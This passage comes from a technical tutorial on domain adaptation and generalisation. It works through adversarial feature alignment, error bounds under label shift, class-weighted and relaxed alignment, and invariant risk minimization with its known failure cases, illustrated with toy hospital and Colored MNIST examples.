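Adversarial training improved results on 9 of the 12 pairs with word counts, so the gain is probably real, but it is tiny. Switching to the autoencoder features helped far more. Those features made the domains easier to tell apart than word counts did, which Ganin and colleagues admit seems to contradict the theory. A possible explanation is that the joint error fell by more than the distance rose, because the new features made the same words of praise predictive in both domains.

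The gains were much larger on images. When the source was about 500,000 computer-generated house numbers and the target was photographs of real ones, adversarial training closed almost 80% of the gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on target labels.

### Why it works for digits on coloured backgrounds

The standard example of success starts with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. Ganin and colleagues built a target domain, MNIST-M, by laying the digits over patches of colour photographs and inverting the patch's pixels wherever the digit had ink. People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained only on MNIST does poorly on them. Adversarial training considerably improved accuracy on MNIST-M.

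No MNIST image looks like an MNIST-M image, so the inputs of the two domains don't overlap. The inputs in the square with two projections didn't overlap either, and there unlabelled data could not distinguish a perfect encoder from a useless one. Wu and colleagues explain the difference between the two cases by changing the square slightly. They keep the source the same but place the target on the vertical axis, where x₁ is always 0, with label 1 above the centre and label 0 below it.

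| | Horizontal encoder (x₁) | Vertical encoder (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| JS between the domains, in bits | 1 | 0 |
| Target error | 0.5 | 0 |

The horizontal encoder gives every target input the value 0, while the source values spread from −1 to 1, so a domain classifier could separate the two domains perfectly. Only the vertical encoder aligns the domains, and it happens to be the right one. In MNIST-M, the background corresponds to x₁. Replacing it leaves the digit as the only signal that looks the same in both domains, so an encoder that aligns the domains has to use the digit.

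This explanation needs two further conditions. First, the shared signal has to mean the same thing in both domains. If the target labels on the axis were reversed, training would still pick the vertical encoder, and every target prediction would be wrong. Second, the class of encoders has to be limited. A more flexible encoder could output x₂ for source inputs and −x₂ for inputs on the axis, which would align the domains just as perfectly but give a target error of 1. Similarly, a large enough image network could use the coloured background to map the 3s of MNIST-M onto the 8s of MNIST and the 8s onto the 3s. Presumably this doesn't happen much because image networks tend to process similar shapes in similar ways, but the objective does not guarantee this.

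### A perfect alignment that reverses the labels

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this concern with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have label 1. A head that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain.

An encoder that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant. But the label is 1 above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target, so any prediction a head makes at a given value is right in one domain and wrong in the other.

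| Head on the aligned representation | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 1 above 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicts 1 above 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always predicts 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicts 1 below 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The head's source and target errors always sum to 1, so training it to do better in the source makes it do worse in the target. The classic bound still holds, because the encoder raised the joint error from 0 to 1. The information deficit is zero within each domain but one bit in an equal pool of the two, and all of that bit comes from the unstable label relation.

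A second encoder shows that the objective can have the same value whether or not this problem occurs. Like the first, it adds 1 to negative inputs, but it maps each positive input x to 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target inputs. Both domains are still evenly spread between 0 and 1, but label 1 now lies above ½ in both. The two encoders have the same source loss and the same JS, but the target error is 1 with the first and 0 with the second.

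A validation method that Ganin and colleagues used to choose λ without target labels would not detect this failure either. It labels the target inputs with the trained predictor, uses those labels to train a second predictor that adapts from the target back to the source, and tests the second predictor on the true source labels. In the interval example, the first predictor reverses every target label. If the second round of training finds the same encoder, the second predictor reverses the labels again and gets every source label right, so the validation score is perfect although every target prediction is wrong.

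### What a difference in label shares forces

In the interval example, half the inputs have label 1 in both domains. If the shares of the labels differ, perfect alignment must cause errors, whichever encoder achieves it. Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (√JS_Y − √JS_Z)²

where JS_Y is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label shares of the two domains, JS_Z is the one between the representations, and JS_Y is at least as large as JS_Z. The square root of JS is a proper distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality, and the proof goes through the head's predictions:

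1. The predictions are a function of Z, so they can't differ between the domains by more than Z does. Their distance is at most √JS_Z.
2. Within one domain, the distance between the shares of the true labels and of the predicted labels is at most the square root of the error.
3. Going from the source labels to the source predictions, on to the target predictions and then to the target labels gives √JS_Y ≤ √(source error) + √JS_Z + √(target error).
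4. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, which turns this into the result.

For example, suppose that 50% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs have label 1. Then JS_Y is 0.147 bits, and the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.073 if the representation is invariant.

A simpler argument gives a much higher limit. With an invariant representation, the head predicts label 1 for the same share p of inputs in both domains. If the true share in a domain is ρ, the head's error there is at least |p − ρ|, because each mistake changes the count of 1s by only one. Adding the two domains gives

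source error + target error ≥ |p − ρ_S| + |p − ρ_T| ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T|

In the example, the limit is 0.40, more than five times the other limit. If the representation is not invariant, p can differ between the domains by at most the total variation distance d, so the limit becomes |ρ_S − ρ_T| − d. With more than two labels, the total variation distance between the label shares replaces |ρ_S − ρ_T|.

For invariant representations, the simple limit is always at least twice the limit of Zhao and colleagues, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits never exceeds the total variation distance. Without invariance, their limit can occasionally be more useful. For example, if a label's share is 0% in one domain and 10% in the other, and a two-valued representation takes one of its values 42.5% of the time in the first domain and 57.5% in the second, their limit is 0.005, while the simple limit is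 negative and therefore uninformative.

The limit of 0.40 is also attainable. Suppose a perfect source head predicts 1 for half of the inputs. In the target, it can correctly classify 50% of the inputs as positive and 10% as negative. The remaining 40% are positives that it misclassifies because the encoder had to put them among the negatives to make the distributions match.

In the toy case, the disease rate is 0.88 in the first hospital and 0.56 in the second, so any encoder that aligned the hospitals perfectly would have a summed error of at least 0.32. The fine encoder, which doesn't align them, has a summed error of 0.06.

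### Digit experiments with unequal classes

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in adversarial training on three collections of digits: MNIST, USPS (scanned from envelopes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each collection contains the digits in different proportions. They shrank every image to 16 by 16 grey pixels and used the same small network throughout. In all four source–target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising.

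The theory predicts this pattern if training first finds the shared signal and then over-aligns the domains. But the collections also differ in handwriting, resolution and background clutter, and gradual mixing of classes would produce the same curves even if the label shares were equal. Under either explanation, stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires target labels.

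Wu and colleagues isolated the effect better by changing only the class proportions. They adapted a model from MNIST to MNIST-M, where adversarial training normally works, and sampled the target images with a different weight for each digit.

| Target classes | Weight of digit 0 | Weight of digit 9 | Weights of the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild skew | 0.25 | 0.75 | random, 0.25 to 0.75 |
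| Strong skew | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | random, 0.0625 to 0.9375 |

(The paper prints the weight of digit 9 in the mild case as 9, presumably a slip for 0.75.) The most common digit can be up to 3 times as common as the rarest under the mild skew and 15 times under the strong one. If the ten digits are equally common in the source, the total variation distance between the source and target label shares is roughly 0.15 and 0.25, respectively. A perfectly invariant representation would have a summed error at least as large as this distance.

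They trained for 100 epochs in three ways: without skew, with skew and ordinary adversarial training, and with skew and an "oracle" that resampled the source to match the target's class proportions. Ordinary training reached a clearly lower target accuracy than oracle training, and the gap was wider under the strong skew. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely. Still, the design is convincing, since the images and the network stayed the same and correcting the proportions was enough to make adversarial training work again. Real hospitals, however, have no oracle to supply the target's class proportions.

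### Asking for less than a perfect match

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, a team led by a different Wu, start from a sorting problem. If half the source pictures show dogs and only a quarter of the target pictures do, a perfectly aligned encoder with a perfect source head can't exceed 75% accuracy in the target. They propose to relax the requirement. Instead of equal distributions, training should ensure only that no representation value is more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source:

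P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

This ratio plays the same role as ρ did for the raw inputs. The change in frequencies adds at most β times the source error, so it adds nothing if the source error is zero. The requirement allows the source to contain things that the target lacks, but not the reverse. It resembles the matching-support condition that Ruan and colleagues derived.

β has to be large enough to allow for the change in label shares. An encoder that separates two classes perfectly needs a ratio of at least the larger of ρ_T/ρ_S and (1 − ρ_T)/(1 − ρ_S), which is 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 1.8 for the shares of 50% and 90%. A β that is too small forces errors, as full alignment does, but a large β weakens the guarantee when the source error isn't zero, as the ratio of 5.25 did for the fine encoder.

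In their experiments on synthetic and real data, relaxed alignment improved target accuracy when the label shares differed between the domains and did about as well as full alignment otherwise. Relaxed alignment doesn't help with the interval example, where the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best source head still gets every target label wrong.

### Aligning each class separately

Another remedy keeps the exact match but applies it within each class. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, say that a representation satisfies *generalised label shift* if

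P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every label y

The diseased X-rays of both hospitals would then have the same distribution of representations, and so would the healthy ones, while the share of diseased patients could differ. A perfect classifier is compatible with this condition, unlike with full invariance. The guarantee is simple too. Under the condition, a head has the same error rate on each class in both domains, and its overall error is an average of those rates, so

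source error + target error ≤ 2 × (largest error rate on any class in the source)

With the same shares of 50% and 90%, a head that misses 10% of the positives and wrongly flags 20% of the negatives has an error of 0.15 in the source and 0.11 in the target. The sum is 0.26, which is within this guarantee's limit of 0.40. It is also lower than the sum for any invariant representation, which is at least 0.40.

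Training for this condition directly would need target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source example by w_y = P_T(Y=y)/P_S(Y=y) and align the weighted source with the target. They estimate the weights from the head's predictions. In the example:

1. On labelled source data, count how often each prediction occurs with each true label. The head predicts 1 on 45% of source inputs that are truly 1 and on 10% that are truly 0. It predicts 0 on 5% that are truly 1 and on 40% that are truly 0.
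2. On unlabelled target data, count the predictions. The head predicts 1 for 83% and 0 for 17%.
3. Solve 0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₀ = 0.83 and 0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₀ = 0.17. The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, which gives the correct target share of 1.8 × 50% = 90%.

Small samples make the equations unstable, so in practice the method uses the non-negative weights that fit them best. Adding the weights to three adversarial methods improved all of them, most when the label shares differed greatly between the domains. The approach is the same as the oracle in the skewed-digit experiment, except that it estimates the label proportions instead of using the true ones.

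The estimate assumes that each class looks the same in both domains, which is false in the toy case. The fine encoder's source head predicts disease for 58% of the target X-rays. Solving the equations gives a disease share of 37% in the second hospital, but the true share is 56%. Healthy X-rays are mostly b2 in the second hospital and less often so in the first, and the equations account for this difference with a larger number of healthy patients. Even the true weights would only reduce the distance between the hospitals from 0.40 to 0.23, so training would keep changing an encoder that needed no change.

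The method fails on the interval example without any visible sign of failure. The source head predicts 1 for half of the target inputs, so both weights are correctly estimated as 1, and the weighted source matches the target perfectly. But the inputs with label 1 lie above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target.

Shui and colleagues also argue for matching within classes, because there are only a few labels to condition on, whereas two continuous representations almost never take the same value. They use the classifier's own guesses as target labels, correct for the label shares, and keep some ordinary alignment to stop the guesses from going badly wrong early on. Poor guesses make the encoder pull together the wrong classes, and in the interval example every guess is wrong.

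### Learning from both domains before aligning them

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first train the encoder on unlabelled inputs from both domains. Usually, the encoder learns what to keep only from source labels, and target inputs are used only for alignment. They use a contrastive loss as in CLIP, but with two altered versions of an image in place of an image and its caption, and train a domain classifier against the encoder as before. They then freeze the encoder and train a head on source labels.

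The contrastive loss makes it harder for the encoder to align the domains by discarding information, because an encoder that gave every image the same output could not tell different images apart. When Jiao and colleagues trained networks from scratch, their method outperformed the comparable networks on four of the six transfers in Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects. A version with a different architecture outperformed its own baseline on four of those six transfers and on five of six in a similar collection.

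They also prove a bound on the excess risk that depends on the number of source labels m, the dimension d of the representation, the dimension p of the input and a measure β of how smooth the functions are. With enough unlabelled inputs n, the error shrinks as m^(−β/(2β+d)), a rate that doesn't depend on p. But "enough" means n ≥ m^(2(β+p+d+2)/(2β+d)), which grows with p. With β = 1, d = 10 and an input dimension of only 100, 100 labels would require more than 10³⁷ unlabelled inputs, so the sample sizes in the theorem are clearly not a guide to practice.

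The step from source to target is less impressive because it follows directly from the assumptions. Jiao and colleagues assume that the representation Z has the same distribution in both domains and that the labels Y given Z do too, so any predictor based on Z has the same risk in both. These assumptions imply equal label shares, so the result can't apply to hospitals with different rates of disease. Jiao and colleagues also assume that both domains share the labelling rule on the raw inputs, but the coarse encoder example shows that this doesn't make the relation between Z and Y stable.

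### When to align

A hospital considering adversarial training can settle most of the question before running it:

1. *Compare the label shares.* Hospitals often know how common a disease is among their patients without knowing who has it. The difference in shares minus the source error is the lowest target error that full alignment can leave. In the toy case that is 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28, so full alignment would be a bad idea.
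2. *Ask what separates the domains.* If it is a scanner, a background or something else with no bearing on the label, and the shares are close, align. This is the MNIST-M case. Stop raising λ if the source error starts to climb.
3. *If the shares differ, ask whether each class looks the same in both places.* If it does, align with class weights, or use relaxed alignment with β set from the shares.
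4. *If the mix of cases within a class has changed, as with b1 and b2, don't align.* An encoder that keeps those cases apart needs no alignment, and for one that merges them the correction by groups is safer.
5. *Keep the unaligned encoder as a candidate.* Unlabelled data can't reveal a reversal like the one in the interval example, but a few target labels would.

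## Using several labelled domains to find a stable relation

Labelled data can also come from a second source domain. Suppose the first two hospitals have labelled their X-rays, and someone wants to train one encoder and one head on both sets for a third hospital that has no labels. Researchers call this problem *domain generalisation* if the third hospital contributes no data to the training.

### What a second labelled domain reveals

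In the first hospital, 60% of the X-rays that map to B show disease, but labels from that hospital alone are not enough to check whether the rate is the same elsewhere. With labels from the second hospital, we can see that the rate there is 30%. Wu and colleagues use several sources because conditional label shift can be observed only by comparing labelled domains. If each hospital labelled 100 X-rays, about 20 from the first and 60 from the second would map to B, and the gap between 60% and 30% would be about 2.4 standard errors.

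A stable label relation, in which each value has the same label probabilities in every domain, amounts to one equation. If domain e makes up a share w_e of the pooled data, the equation is

I(Y; domain | Z) = Σ w_e · E_e[D(P_e(Y|Z) ‖ P_pool(Y|Z))] = 0

Each KL divergence is zero only if that domain's label probabilities match the pool's. The quantity is the last term of the pooled deficit formula. The two-probe check for merged groups can estimate it, with the domain name in place of the group.

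| Encoder | Probability of disease, hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | I(Y; domain \| Z) | Distance between representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Coarse, at B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| Fine | same at every value | same at every value | 0 | 0.40 |

A representation can therefore be invariant without having a stable label relation, and can have a stable label relation without being invariant. The constant encoder aligns the hospitals perfectly but has the least stable label relation of the three encoders. The fine encoder leaves the hospitals 0.40 apart, but its label relation is perfectly stable.

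The condition only compares values that occur in more than one domain, so an encoder can satisfy it trivially by giving each domain different values. An encoder that recorded the scanner's serial number, for example, would never give two hospitals the same value.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to train for this property directly. They look for an encoder on which a single head is the best head in every training domain:

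- minimise Σ R_e(f∘φ) over the encoder φ and the head f, summing over the training domains e;
- subject to the condition that, in each training domain, no other head on φ has a lower risk than f.

Under log loss, the best head in a domain outputs that domain's label probabilities at each value of the representation z. One head can therefore be best in every domain if and only if those probabilities agree wherever domains share a value of z, which is the definition of a stable label relation. Squared error gives the same result for two labels, but for labels with more than two numerical values it only requires the average label at each z to agree across domains. The equivalence also requires the class of heads to contain the true label probabilities.

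Of the five ways to group the toy inputs, only the fine encoder satisfies the condition for the first two hospitals. Merging a with b1 comes close, with probabilities of 0.957 and 0.966, but the other groupings do not.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that aligning the domains can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. In their example, one variable causes the label, and the label causes a second variable. The first variable has the same relation to the label in every domain, but its distribution changes between domains. An encoder that aligned the domains would therefore have to distort or discard the first variable, the only one worth keeping.

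### Colored MNIST

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses handwritten digits in two colours. Digits 0–4 get the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 get 1. Flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the final label. The colour matches the final label, except that it is flipped with a probability that depends on the domain.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
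|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flipping the colour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P(Y = 1), high digit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(Y = 1), colour 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P(Y = 1), high digit and colour 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| P(Y = 1), low digit and colour 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Training on the pooled data produces a predictor that follows the colour. Its error rate is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. Its log loss rises from an average of 0.511 bits in the training domains to 1.99 bits in the test domain, which is worse than the 1 bit it would have if it always predicted a probability of one half. A predictor that uses only the digit has an error rate of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.811 bits in all three domains.

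Two representations are stable across the training domains, the constant one and the digit. Invariant risk minimization selects the digit because it has the lower loss. Adding the colour to the digit lowers the training loss by 0.300 bits, while I(Y; domain | Z) for the two together is only 0.012 bits, which is weak evidence against the colour. A method that minimized the sum of the training loss and I(Y; domain | Z) would keep the colour.

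The choice of loss also matters. Wu and colleagues prove that with error rate in place of log loss, invariant risk minimization must select the colour. In every training cell of the table, the more likely label is the one that matches the colour, so "output the colour" is the best head in both domains, even for an encoder that also keeps the digit. The label probabilities differ between the domains, but under error rate the best head depends only on which label is more likely.

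### A penalty in place of the constraint

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for every domain, which makes it hard to train with. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They fold the encoder and the head into one function φ that outputs a score, and let the head be multiplication by a fixed number w = 1. The objective is

Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

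The slope is zero if rescaling all the scores would not lower the loss in that domain. A pooled colour predictor gives the label it chooses a probability of about 0.85, which is too low for the domain where the colour is right 90% of the time and too high for the one where it is right 80% of the time. The slopes therefore have opposite signs, and the penalty reduces the network's reliance on the colour. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary pooled training.

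The best head for a domain might differ in more than scale. Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether unstable predictors could pass this test, and left the question open.

### A bound for several sources

Wu and colleagues extend their exact split to several sources. Let f_e be the best head for source e. For any encoder,

largest target loss of any f_e ≤ largest source loss + largest change between sources + adaptation gap

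The change between sources is the increase in loss when the head f_e moves from source e to another source e′, which their single-source split breaks into a KL term, an entropy change and an input shift. The *predictor adaptation gap* is defined in two steps:

1. For each source e′, find the head whose loss rises most between e′ and the target.
2. Take the source for which that rise is smallest.

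The proof adds and subtracts the loss of f_e in e′, then takes the worst case of each difference.

To test it on the toy case, suppose a makes up 40% of the third hospital's X-rays, b1 54% and b2 6%, so that 90% of the cases at B show disease.

| Log loss in bits | Coarse encoder | Fine encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Largest source loss | 0.643 | 0.229 |
| Largest change between sources | 0.379 | 0.115 |
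| Adaptation gap | 0.440 | −0.115 |
| Bound | 1.46 | 0.229 |
| True largest target loss | 1.08 | 0.115 |

The first two terms come from labelled source data. The gap contains the target loss itself, so computing it requires already knowing the target loss. It defines the difference between the target and the nearest source but does not limit it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some condition on the target is needed. The bound does show that a larger encoder class can lower the source losses while allowing encoders with a larger gap. Requiring a stable relation removes the KL and entropy terms among the sources and shrinks the class, which may reduce the gap.

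### Stable on the sources, bad in the target

Three examples show how the gap can be large even though every source term is small. In the first, the input x lies between −2 and 3. The label is 1 between −1 and 1, 0 elsewhere below 2, and 0 or 1 with equal probability above 2. Most inputs fall below 0 in source 1, between 0 and 2 in source 2, and above 2 in the target. In each domain, the two rarer regions have a share ε.

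The encoder outputs |x|, and the head predicts 1 when |x| is at most 1, which is a stable relation. With ε = 0.05, the error is 0.025 in both sources and 0.45 in the target. No predictor could do better in the target, because most inputs there have random labels, although Wu and colleagues present the result as a failure of the representation. The stable relation still holds in the target. The input-shift term causes the whole increase in error, because the inputs moved to a region where labels were already random.

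Their second example, a real failure, modifies the square with two projections. Both sources put nearly all their inputs in the top-right quadrant, with label 1, and the bottom-left, with label 0. The other two quadrants hold a share ε each, and their labels form a chequered pattern that differs between the sources. For both the horizontal and vertical encoders, the relation is stable, the distribution is the same in both sources and the source error is ε. The target puts nearly all its inputs in the two rare quadrants, with label 1 at the bottom right and 0 at the top left. With ε = 0.05, the horizontal encoder's target error is still 0.05, but the vertical encoder's is 0.95. The second labelled source did not help because it differed from the first only where there was almost no data.

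The third example is what Wu and colleagues call *distribution memorization*. If the target inputs don't overlap with the source inputs, an encoder can keep everything useful and add one bit that is 0 on every source input and 1 on every target input. A linear head can use this bit to predict label 1 for every target input without changing its predictions on the sources. The source error is zero and the relation is stable across the sources, but the target error is one half when the target labels are balanced. The source data don't rule out such a bit, though training has no particular reason to produce it, since it never varies in the training data.

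### Skewed digits and a delayed penalty

Wu and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with different mixes of digits in the two training domains. A parameter p sets the share of low digits to p/(1+p) in one domain and 1/(1+p) in the other, so at p = 1 low digits make up half of each domain. The table gives accuracies with 100,000 sampled images per domain.

| p | Share of low digits in the two domains | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
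|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| 0.6 | 38%, 62% | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| 0.5 | 33%, 67% | 0.752 | 0.598 |
| 0.4 | 29%, 71% | 0.774 | 0.505 |
| 0.3 | 23%, 77% | 0.828 | 0.267 |
| 0.1 | 9%, 91% | 0.846 | 0.167 |

A predictor that used only the digit would score 0.75 in training and testing, and one that used only the colour would score 0.85 and 0.10. As the skew grows, the network moves from near the first to near the second. (One sentence in the paper has the direction of p backwards.)

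Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that a stable relation is not enough and that input shift among the sources also has to be small, but their own formula doesn't explain the result. The label entropy is 0.811 bits given any digit, so changing the mix of digits adds nothing to the input-shift term of the digit representation, which also still satisfies the constraint. It seems more likely that the skew caused the penalty or the training procedure to fail.

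They also found that IRMv1 failed on the ordinary Colored MNIST when the penalty was on from the start: the source losses were low, but the test loss was high. Training for 190 steps without the penalty and then switching it on worked. They explain the first stage as pre-training, which confines the later search to a small neighbourhood of encoders and so reduces the adaptation gap. Consistent with this, the network's weights moved less than 8% as far in the second stage as in the first, but that doesn't show that the smaller neighbourhood caused the improvement.

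### How many domains it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability across the training domains carries over to all the domains they consider if the data and the encoder are linear and the training domains are varied enough. For d input variables and a representation of rank r, their theorem requires at least d − r + d/r domains. With 100 variables and a rank of 10, that is 100 domains. They call the theorem pessimistic and note that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

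In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that a linear encoder can combine unstable features into something that looks stable if the features are normally distributed and there are no more training domains than unstable features.

Suppose two measurements depend on local practice. Each has a noise variance of 1, and its average for healthy patients is the negative of its average for diseased patients.

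| | Average of first measurement, diseased | Average of second | Average of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each measurement on its own has an unstable relation to the disease. Their sum has exactly the same relation to the disease in the first two hospitals, and predicting disease when the sum is positive gives an error of 1.7% in both. In the third hospital, the same rule has an error of 98.3%. The method would include the sum because it lowers the training loss and satisfies the constraint.

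Counting equations gives the number of domains needed. A weighted sum of unstable features looks stable only if its average, relative to the noise, is the same in every domain, which gives one equation per domain. There is one weight for each unstable feature, so a solution generally exists until there are more domains than unstable features. In this case, another training hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would have shown that the weighted sum was unstable.

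Two labelled domains might not be enough, even after the encoder has found everything relevant to the label. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that a new domain can change the label's causes, its frequency or its effects, and that each change needs a different correction. In a picture of a horse, the head is a cause because it helps to define the label, while a saddle is an effect because it is there due to the horse. If a representation mixes causes and effects, it is unclear which correction to apply, so Ng and colleagues separate the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

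Their guarantee for recovering this information requires 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of hidden variables and m is the number of direct links among those variables and the label. With 10 variables and 15 links, that is 36 domains, while the PACS image collection has four.

### What the penalty lets through

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, answered the question Arjovsky and colleagues had left open. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss. With the original flip rates, the practical method finds the predictor that uses only the digit. That predictor has a loss of 0.375 in the reversed test domain, compared with 0.985 for pooled training and 0.5 for always predicting 0.

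They then lowered the label noise to 0.1 and set the colour flip rates of the two training domains to 0.2 and 0.25. Let the predictor output s if the digit and the colour both indicate label 1, and t if the digit indicates 1 and the colour −1, with the signs reversed in the opposite cases. The slope is zero in a domain with colour flip rate β when

s²(0.9 − 0.8β) + t²(0.1 + 0.8β) = s(0.9 − β) + t(β − 0.1)

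Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that passes in two domains passes in all of them. Of the four solutions of this symmetric kind, one is always 0, one is the digit predictor (s = t = 0.8), and two use the colour. The method selects the colour solution with s = 0.956 and t = 0.294 because it has the lowest training loss of the four.

| Loss | Pooled training | Digit predictor | Selected by the linear method |
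|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain, flip rate 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training domain, flip rate 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test domain, flip rate 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The method meant to remove the colour relies on it more than pooled training does. Adding more domains with flip rates below 0.28 would not help. The full constraint, with unrestricted heads, rules out the colour solutions, so the failure comes from reducing the head to a single number. All three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates and have the same error rate, so the failure here harms only the confidence of their predictions.

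Sampling noise is also a problem. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains in which both forms of the method succeed and changed the flip rates by at most 0.005, roughly as a finite sample would. The only predictor that then satisfied the exact linear constraint was the one that always answers 0. A moderate λ tolerates such noise better, but they knew of no principled way to choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen their settings partly by performance on the test domain, which a hospital without target labels couldn't do.

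When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks with random settings, IRMv1 clearly beat pooled training on the original Colored MNIST. However, the network with the best training objective did notably worse in the test domain than always answering 0.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse. On two versions of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty ended at a log loss of 0.69 nats (1 bit), the loss from always predicting a probability of one half. Another principle, which keeps the average representation of each class the same across domains, reached 0.64 and 0.29 nats, compared with 0.58 and 0.24 for a predictor trained without the misleading signal.

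Even with a perfect version of the constraint, the method can choose badly between two stable predictors. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case in which one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain. If θ is negative in all the training domains, the method selects the second predictor, which is worse wherever θ is positive. The difference between the domains is again an input shift.

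### Comparisons with pooled training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare such methods fairly. They ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets with three rules for choosing the settings, and argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete. Carefully tuned pooled training matched the best published results, and no other algorithm beat it by more than 1% on average.

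*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists similar findings from other benchmarks, including a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of pooled training, beat all the recent methods on DomainBed. The paper's convincing explanation is that a photograph and a sketch of a dog have the same label, so one classifier can be right in every domain of these benchmarks. These benchmarks contain little conditional label shift that a stable relation could help with, so we can learn little from them about hospitals whose labels differ.

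*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) handles changes in label proportions and in the appearance of each class together, and reports the best results so far on standard benchmarks and on collections with many rare classes. It proves that the target risk is at most a weighted average of the source risks plus a constant times the distance from the target to the mixture of sources with the same weights. As with the earlier bound, measuring that distance requires data from the target.

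They also claim that their training loss controls the distance between a class's representations in different domains. The theorem bounds this distance by the loss plus two other terms, one of which is the diameter of the whole representation space. The distance can never exceed that diameter, so the bound would hold whatever the loss was, and any support for the method has to come from its experiments.

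Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, and require every target to be close to a common reference distribution. They also assume that the labelling rule on the representation is the same in every domain. Their measure of invariance depends only on how far the domains' representations are from the reference. With the average of the two hospitals as the reference, the measure is 2.45 for the coarse encoder and 2.30 for the fine one, so the encoder with the unstable relation gets the better score. The measure is meaningful only if the labelling rule is the same in every domain, and checking that assumption requires labelled domains.

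### Using the domain instead of removing it

The methods so far try to find a predictor that works without knowing the domain. Zhu and colleagues defend the opposite approach for *posterior drift*, their term for domains whose best classifiers differ substantially. They give the predictor some *metadata* about the domain, such as a description of the person who labelled the sentences, or a sample of unlabelled inputs. They prove that the lowest possible error rates satisfy

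pooled ≥ with metadata ≥ with full knowledge of the domain

The first inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the metadata. The second holds because metadata add nothing once the domain is known.

They also show that the first gap is at most the probability that the best pooled predictor and the best informed predictor disagree. The gap is at least the informed predictor's average margin over all inputs, counting the margin as zero where the two predictors agree. The margin is the difference between the informed predictor's two highest label probabilities. With two labels, the gap equals this lower bound.

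With the coarse encoder and equal numbers of X-rays from the first two hospitals, the best pooled head predicts no disease at B and has an error of 0.18. A head that also takes the hospital as input predicts disease at B in the first hospital and has an average error of 0.16. The two heads disagree on 10% of the X-rays, where the pooled head's error is 0.6 and the other head's is 0.4, so the gap is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. With the fine encoder, the gap is zero.

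Under log loss, the corresponding gain is I(Y; domain | Z), which invariance learning is meant to reduce to zero. A large value can therefore be a reason to change the encoder or to give the head information about the domain. The second option requires metadata that are informative about a new domain. The name of a third hospital would be useless to a head trained on two others, but that hospital's share of implants among shadows would let the head correct its prediction at B.

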